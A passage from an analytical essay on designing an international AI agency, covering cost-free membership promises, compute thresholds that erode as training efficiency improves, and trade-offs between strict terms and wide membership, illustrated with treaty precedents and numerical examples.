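WAICO could become more demanding. Magliveras thinks it might produce legally binding principles without a new treaty. If the Council cannot reach consensus, it can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting. With 37 members, the quorum is 25, so 17 votes could be enough. Magliveras also cites Arindrajit Basu's suggestion in *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) that China will use WAICO's work to influence discussions at the UN.

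### The nuclear ban treaty

The closest precedent for entry conditions that require members to give up nothing is the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. It prohibits its members from developing, possessing or using nuclear weapons, and from letting other states station them on their territory. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it. More than seventy states have since joined, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has.

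The less a state would have to change to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the more likely it is to have joined. A nuclear-armed state would have to destroy its arsenal, a state that hosts another country's nuclear weapons would have to send them back, and a NATO member would have to stop relying on American nuclear weapons for its defence. No NATO member has joined. Most of the states that joined had already promised in the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, so the new treaty required little more of them.

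Kazakhstan and South Africa are exceptions. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons, took on a duty to help the victims of those tests. Both countries had also already given up the nuclear weapons on their territory in the 1990s. Their membership is some evidence of their intentions, but mainly because of that earlier disarmament.

Supporters of the treaty know that it cannot disarm anyone directly. They hope to make nuclear weapons less acceptable, so that banks refuse to finance them and voters in nuclear-armed states turn against them. This could take decades, and such a slow change would be hard to trace to the treaty. No nuclear-armed state has given up its weapons since the treaty took effect in 2021. An AI agency made up only of states without frontier developers would have much the same problem.

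### What a free promise can still do

A promise that is no evidence of a state's intent may still have an effect, for example by helping to establish a norm. If a hundred states agree that developers should test models before release, campaigners and courts in a frontier state can point to an international standard. But as the examples of Colombia and Taiwan suggested, a published rule may serve much the same purpose even if the agency has no members, and frontier states may dismiss a norm that requires no sacrifice from its supporters.

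Promises that cost a state nothing can also close off havens, places where developers could go to escape a rule. Suppose a testing rule costs a developer 8 per model, while moving its work abroad would cost 5 in the most convenient host state, 7 in the next and 12 in the least convenient. If the first two host states adopt the rule, escaping it would cost 12, so the developer stays at home and tests. If only the least convenient one adopts it, the developer still moves to the most convenient.

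The value of such promises therefore depends on who makes them. Promises from sixty members without cheap power or large data centres may achieve less than promises from two members with both. The argument also requires some frontier state to have a rule that developers want to escape. If the United States and China both stay out and require no testing, developers have no reason to look for a haven. California and the EU already have some rules, so the argument has some force today, but how much depends on how burdensome developers find those rules.

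A promise can also start to constrain a state after it joins. Many states joined the NPT when they could not have built a nuclear weapon, and some of them now have industries that probably could, so a promise that once required little of them now rules out a real option. If AI development spreads, the same could happen to states that gave up nothing by joining an AI agency. It would be easier to get their agreement now than after their companies have something to lose.

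How well this works depends on how easily members can leave. Suppose a state has a 10 percent chance of acquiring a frontier developer, and members comply until they withdraw. Once the state has a developer, compliance costs a willing government 5 a year and an unwilling one 20. Membership is again worth 10.

| Terms of withdrawal | Expected cost to a willing state | Expected cost to an unwilling state | Who joins |
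|---|---|---|---|
| After one year's notice | 0.5 | 2 | Both |
| After ten years' notice | 5 | 20 | Willing only |

If withdrawing requires ten years' notice, even a state with no developers reveals something by joining, provided it takes seriously the chance of acquiring one. WAICO members can withdraw on one year's notice, so if its Council did adopt binding rules, a member that disliked them would not have to follow them for long.

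Long notice periods have limits too, because a government may break its promise when the stakes are high enough. States may also leave once a promise becomes harder to keep. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland belonged to the landmine ban, but after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine they decided they might need the mines and withdrew.

### Thresholds that stop applying

A promise that requires no change from a state now may bind it later, depending also on how the rule defines the models it covers. Many proposals use training compute, because developers can calculate it before training. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

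Compute is a stand-in for what a model can do, and the relationship between the two changes quickly. Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI use the term "governance misspecification" for rules that fail because such a stand-in stops working as intended. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that developers' algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years (10²⁶ ÷ 36). Because the estimate is uncertain, the table also shows a slower rate.

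| Years from now | Operations needed if efficiency rises sixfold a year | Operations needed if it rises threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

In the earlier example, a customer needed 100,000 chips for 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. After two years of sixfold annual gains in training efficiency, about 2,800 of the same chips could produce an equally capable model in the same time. Many more states could host a cluster of that size. If the threshold stayed at 10²⁶, none of them would have to report it, and membership would still require nothing of them, even though they could now do what only frontier states could do when they joined.

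A fixed threshold may spare frontier developers as well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. Outside estimates of Anthropic's compute had typically been too high, so founders relying on public figures could easily set a threshold too high to cover the models they have in mind. In the extreme case, a frontier state could join an agency with a 10²⁶ threshold and have almost nothing to test.

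A threshold rule can cover more models if it is written to apply to developers rather than to individual models. If a developer trains eight models in a year and only one exceeds the threshold, a rule about models covers that one, but a rule about developers that have ever exceeded the threshold could cover all eight.

An agency could lower its threshold over time, but the right rate depends on what it is trying to prevent. If it is concerned about a fixed level of danger, such as a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall about as fast as efficiency rises, and more states would have to test their models every year. If it is concerned only about the most capable models at any given time, the threshold should follow what the leading developers do, and most members might never have to test.

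The September call refers to capability thresholds instead, which would avoid the problem with compute. A state would have duties once a model on its territory could do certain things, however few operations it took to train. But someone has to test a model to find out what it can do, usually after at least some training, and a state with no testing body might not know that a model had reached the threshold. Founders could use a low compute threshold to decide which models to test and a capability threshold to decide which ones need further controls. Some states that join today without having to change anything would then have to start testing as training became cheaper, if the agency kept lowering the compute threshold and those states had not left.

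## How stricter terms would change who joins an AI agency

An agency that wants to change how states develop advanced AI has to require things frontier states don't already do. Stricter requirements will achieve more if those states join, but also make them more likely to stay out. How severe this trade-off is depends partly on whether every member has to accept the same terms, and partly on what states gain by joining or lose by refusing.

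### The talks in late 2026

Two diplomatic efforts may soon force governments to choose between strict terms and wide membership. In September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker a global AI agreement. He presented the country as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). The planned deal, called the Manchester Compact, would cover independent safety checks, incident reporting and people's ability to intervene (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Britain plans to seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

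Burnham's core principle is that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Nearly any government could endorse this without changing anything. Independent checks would require more of governments, and how much more would depend on who carries them out and what happens when a model fails.

The other effort is at the United Nations. On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. He suggested they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). His term ends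 in December 2026, so his successor will have to complete this effort.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could block terms it disliked. Guterres wants a "globally inclusive" framework, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), and most UN members have no frontier developers. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, describes Burnham's plan as a "coalition of the willing" that must contend with American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable. Such a coalition could require more of its members, but it might not include the United States and China, which matter most.

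### Starting with the willing

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom make a respectable argument for starting small in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). They argue that large bodies tend to become deeper if they begin with a few committed states and admit others gradually. Gilligan disagrees in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), but explains their reasoning with a simple example of eleven states in a line.

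In a version for AI, eleven states might disagree about what share of their most capable models members should test. The keenest wants 100 percent, the next 90, and so on down to 0. Members set one requirement for everyone by simple majority. If all eleven join, they settle on 50 percent, which is what the middle state wants. If only the five keenest join, they settle on 80.

A stricter voting rule can protect that standard after new members join. Suppose changing the standard takes a two-thirds majority, as Downs and colleagues assume. The five founders then admit the next three states, which would have preferred 50, 40 and 30 percent but want membership enough to accept 80. Lowering the standard would take six of the eight votes, and only five members want it lower.

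*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* looks for a similar pattern in GATT and the WTO. Both seem to have increased trade most when they had the fewest members, and the effect faded as more states joined. This fits the argument, but the average effect may also have fallen because later members bargained less actively over tariffs, even if no existing member loosened its commitments.

Starting small also means losing whatever the excluded states would have contributed. This loss matters more for AI than for most subjects because a few states produce most of the risk.

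### Four states and three sets of terms

Suppose four states account for all the risk from advanced AI, which would total 100 points if none of them did anything to reduce it. State A would produce 45 of those points, B 40, C 15, and D none, because it has no AI developers. A already cuts its risk by 30 percent for its own reasons. Membership is worth 10 to each state, and a state joins if the burden of the terms is less than that. The agency can require members to cut their risk by 5, 30 or 60 percent.

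| Terms | Cost to A | Cost to B | Cost to C | Who joins | Points removed beyond the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax (5 percent) | 0 | 1 or less | 1 or less | All four | 2.75 |
| Medium (30 percent) | 0 | 9 | 6 | All four | 16.5 |
| Strict (60 percent) | 8 | 20 | 12 | A and D | 13.5 |
| Strict, with membership worth 21 | 8 | 20 | 12 | All four | 46.5 |

D contributes nothing in any row. Under medium terms, A changes nothing, B removes 12 points (30 percent of 40) and C removes 4.5. Under strict terms, B and C stay out, while A raises its cut from 30 to 60 percent, removing another 13.5 points.

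Every member complies in every row, so compliance figures could not help founders choose between these terms. The number of members would not help much either, since lax and medium terms attract the same four states but medium terms achieve six times as much. Adding up members' cuts would also mislead, because under lax terms the agency could report cuts of 16.25 points, of which A would have made 13.5 anyway.

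Medium terms do better than strict ones only because B joins, so a small change in B's cost could reverse the ranking. If medium terms cost B 11 instead of 9, B stays out, medium terms remove only 4.5 points, and strict terms become the best choice. Founders are unlikely to know B's cost that precisely, and B has a reason to exaggerate it. If founders believe a false figure of 11, they may soften terms that B would have accepted.

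The example also suggests that a coalition of the willing might achieve little. If only C and D are willing to begin, even cutting C's risk to zero would remove just 15 points. The Montreal Protocol took effect with only 29 states and the European Community, but Gilligan notes that these accounted for 82 percent of the world's CFC consumption. An AI agency could hardly start with a comparable share of frontier development unless the United States, and probably China, joined.

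### Different duties for different states

Gilligan argues that the trade-off comes from requiring every member to adopt the same policy. In his model, one state proposes a treaty with a separate pollution limit for each state, and bargaining continues until every invited state accepts. In his numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2.

| Treaty | State 1, the proposer | States 2, 3 and 4, each | State 5 | Total pollution |
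|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Without state 5 | 0.465 | 0.333 | 2 | 3.465 |
| All five states | 0.514 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.182 |

When a treaty includes the most polluting state, states 2, 3 and 4 gain from its reductions, so they accept tighter limits and cut more than they would in a smaller treaty. The proposer keeps some of that gain by easing its own limit slightly. A reluctant state doesn't benefit from its neighbours' pollution, so they don't need to relax their own limits to bring it in.

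The same approach works in the four-state example. If A must cut its risk by 60 percent while B and C need only cut theirs by 30 percent, all three join when membership is worth just 10. Together they remove 30 points, almost twice as much as under the best uniform terms.

But Gilligan's states do not compete through their pollution, whereas frontier states may well compete through AI. Suppose A expects to lose another 3 because its rival B faces looser limits. A's losses under the terms now total 11, so it stays out. B and C still remove 16.5 points, the same as under medium terms for everyone. Unequal terms help only if the state with the heavier duty will accept its rival having a lighter one.

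Gilligan's result also depends on a rule that no treaty takes effect until every invited state has accepted it. Without this rule, State 5 would be better off staying out while the others went ahead, because it would benefit from their cuts without making any. Gilligan acknowledges that the rule is a limitation, because real treaties usually take effect without some of the states concerned.

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) describes another reason separate terms may be unstable. Suppose three regions gain 300 from an agreement, and any two can decide how to divide it. An equal split gives each 100, but two could agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third could then offer one of those two a better deal, and so on. Nordhaus thinks the different national targets in the Kyoto Protocol had this weakness. A formula might avoid some of the bargaining, for example one that increased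 duties with the amount of computing power on a state's territory.

Some terms need to be the same for every state. Guterres told the Security Council that states need common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). If two governments test models in different ways, neither can easily rely on the other's results. Founders could therefore agree on one way to test models but set different limits on what each state may do with them.

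### Rewards for members and penalties for outsiders

Much of what an AI agency would achieve would also benefit states that never join. If a member state tests its models more carefully, neighbouring non-members are safer too. Nordhaus describes the same free-rider problem in climate policy. In his simplest model, each of ten identical countries suffers only a tenth of the damage from its own emissions, so a country acting alone makes only a tenth of the cuts that would be best for the group.

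An ordinary agreement improves on this only slightly. As more countries join, each has to cut more for the sake of the others, so each has more to gain by leaving. In this model, only groups of two or three are stable. If the ten countries formed five pairs, they would make only a fifth of the best cuts.

Membership therefore has to offer something that outsiders cannot get. Xinhua reports that participants at the November summit in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for countries that lack computing power. G7 leaders have discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for AI, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. An agency could also share confidential test results among its members.

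The chips would mainly attract states like D, which have nothing to change. To bring C in under strict terms, the agency would have to offer it a little over 2 in extra benefits, and C would then remove 9 points. B would need a little over 10 extra and would remove 24. Money for inspectors might be enough for C, but a state like B already has money and chips, so it would probably want something only its rivals can provide, such as evidence about what their developers are doing.

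Nordhaus relies on penalties instead. In his proposed club, members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from outsiders. He calculates that a fairly low tariff would secure high participation for carbon prices up to $50 a ton. With a 2 percent tariff, the United States would lose about $10 billion a year by staying out if every other region had joined.

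This threat is more credible than most because the tariffs benefit the countries that impose them. In the tariff treaty described earlier, the other members could punish a cheat only by suspending cooperation, which hurt them too.

In the four-state example, a penalty of 11 on outsiders would bring all four states in under strict terms, just as raising the value of membership from 10 to 21 did. But B would be worse off under the penalty. With the larger benefits, it ends up with 1 (21 minus 20 for complying). With the penalty, it ends up with −10 if it joins and −11 if it does not. It joins only because staying out is worse, like the outsiders in Gruber's account of go-it-alone power, so it has good reason to retaliate or set up a rival body. Nordhaus would change trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but it is hard to imagine China and the United States both accepting that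 for AI.

The nearest equivalent for AI would be to bar outsiders' models from members' markets unless the models pass the agency's tests. Members would lose access to some useful models, and the restriction would matter more to a state that wants to sell AI services than to one that expects AI to decide its military strength. The penalty would also be weak at first, because the first few members control only a small part of the world market. Market access could plausibly influence C, but B would probably need rewards too.

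### Duties that start later

Founders can also vary when duties begin. *The Role of Membership Rules in Regional Organizations* describes a "convoy" model, in which a body sets low entry criteria so that every state in its region can take part, but can later apply different rules to different groups of members. Nordhaus similarly suggests that poor countries take on the club's duties once they reach middle income.

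Suppose the agency admits all four states on medium terms and plans to require a 60 percent cut after five years. B gains 1 a year at first but would lose 10 a year under the stricter duty, so it will leave or cheat when that duty takes effect unless something has changed by then, for example if testing has become cheaper or membership more valuable. Staging allows time for such changes but does not by itself make the duty acceptable. If the treaty fixes the later duty from the start, B at least has to win support to remove it, whereas if members have to vote on it in the fifth year, B can try to block it.

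In September Guterres warned that voluntary pauses in AI development will not work if they are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A treaty could make a pause less isolated by starting a state's duties only when named rivals have joined. Suppose B loses 20 under strict terms, and 11 of that is the advantage it expects to lose if A carries on without limits. If B's duties cannot start before A's, its loss falls to 9 and it joins. A and B then remove 37.5 points between them, even though C stays out. B would still need some way to check that A had started.

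Such clauses can give a reluctant state a lot of power. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after ratification by 55 states, including enough industrialized ones to account for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Once the United States pulled out, the protocol could not reach the second threshold without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the WTO, and the protocol did not require Russia to cut its emissions. An AI treaty that depended on both China and the United States would give each of them similar leverage.

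A state could also name a rival it knows will never join and take credit for a promise that never takes effect. A deadline would limit this. If the rival had not joined within three years, for instance, the state would have to accept the duties anyway or give up its membership.

Observer status would let reluctant states attend meetings without taking on duties. It would keep them in contact with members, though the evidence that such contact changes policy is fairly weak. The bigger risk is that states will observe instead of joining. Suppose observer status is worth 3. Under medium terms B gains only 1 as a member, so it becomes an observer, and the agency's effect falls from 16.5 points to 4.5. Under strict terms even A, which gains 2, would rather observe, and the agency achieves nothing. Observers should therefore get few of the benefits that persuade states to join. They might sit in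 on open meetings but not see confidential incident reports.

### How an agency could measure its own effect

The founders of a real agency would not know the numbers in the four-state example, and they would not learn them later from compliance reports. The agency could collect much better evidence, but only if it planned to do so before states began to change their behavior.

It could start from the record of earlier conduct and plans that founders need to test their draft terms. For each developer, the record should show what share of its models was tested, who tested them, how long the tests took and which incidents it disclosed. For the present talks, the best cut-off is probably the summer of 2026, before Burnham's pledge and the September call for mandatory testing. Researchers could reconstruct much of that period from documents that companies published at the time. A later cut-off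 could reward states that delayed improvements to make their progress look larger.

Staggered deadlines would help separate the agency's effect from a general trend. Suppose ten developers draw lots for their deadlines, and five need outside testing from 2028 and the other five from 2030. By the end of 2029, the share of models with outside tests has risen from 50 to 90 percent in the first group and from 50 to 65 percent in the second. The first group's rise alone would suggest an effect of 40 percentage points, but subtracting the second group's rise of 15 points leaves an estimate of 25.

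The second group's 15-point rise might have happened without the agency. But if those developers were preparing for 2030, the agency caused some of the rise too, and 25 points is an underestimate of its effect. Interviews and internal plans could help researchers decide which is more likely.

Governments may refuse to let a lottery decide whose developers face a rule first, especially if a rival's developers might get two extra years. Staggering the duties would be easier. Some states could start with outside testing and others with incident reporting, then swap two years later. If each state improved mainly on the duty that had fallen due, the deadline would be a more likely cause of the improvement than a general interest in safety.

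This would measure the effect of promises that fall due after entry. To learn whether entry conditions change states, the agency should also follow applicants that it rejects or that give up. If a government began testing models in order to qualify and stopped after the agency turned it down, it had probably started because of the condition. If it continued, it may have wanted the tests anyway or hoped to apply again. The most useful comparison is between applicants that barely met a published standard and those that barely missed it.

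That comparison works only if the agency judges applicants on their conduct. Columbia SIPA's *Who Joins the Club?*, an author's summary of a book on admission to international organizations, reports that geopolitical alignment predicts membership better than economic policy or the quality of government. Allies also get easier terms, as in the WTO. If an AI agency did the same, the states it rejected would differ from its members in their alliances as well as their conduct. To make this visible, independent assessors could publish a score for each applicant before members vote, and members could explain any decision that departed from it.

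An agency that badly needs A and B may never reject either of them, so it would have few cases to compare. It would then have to rely on detailed histories like that of the rice monopoly in Comoros. The agency should record which terms a frontier state resisted, what members offered or threatened, and what the state's developers changed before the government knew whether it would be admitted.
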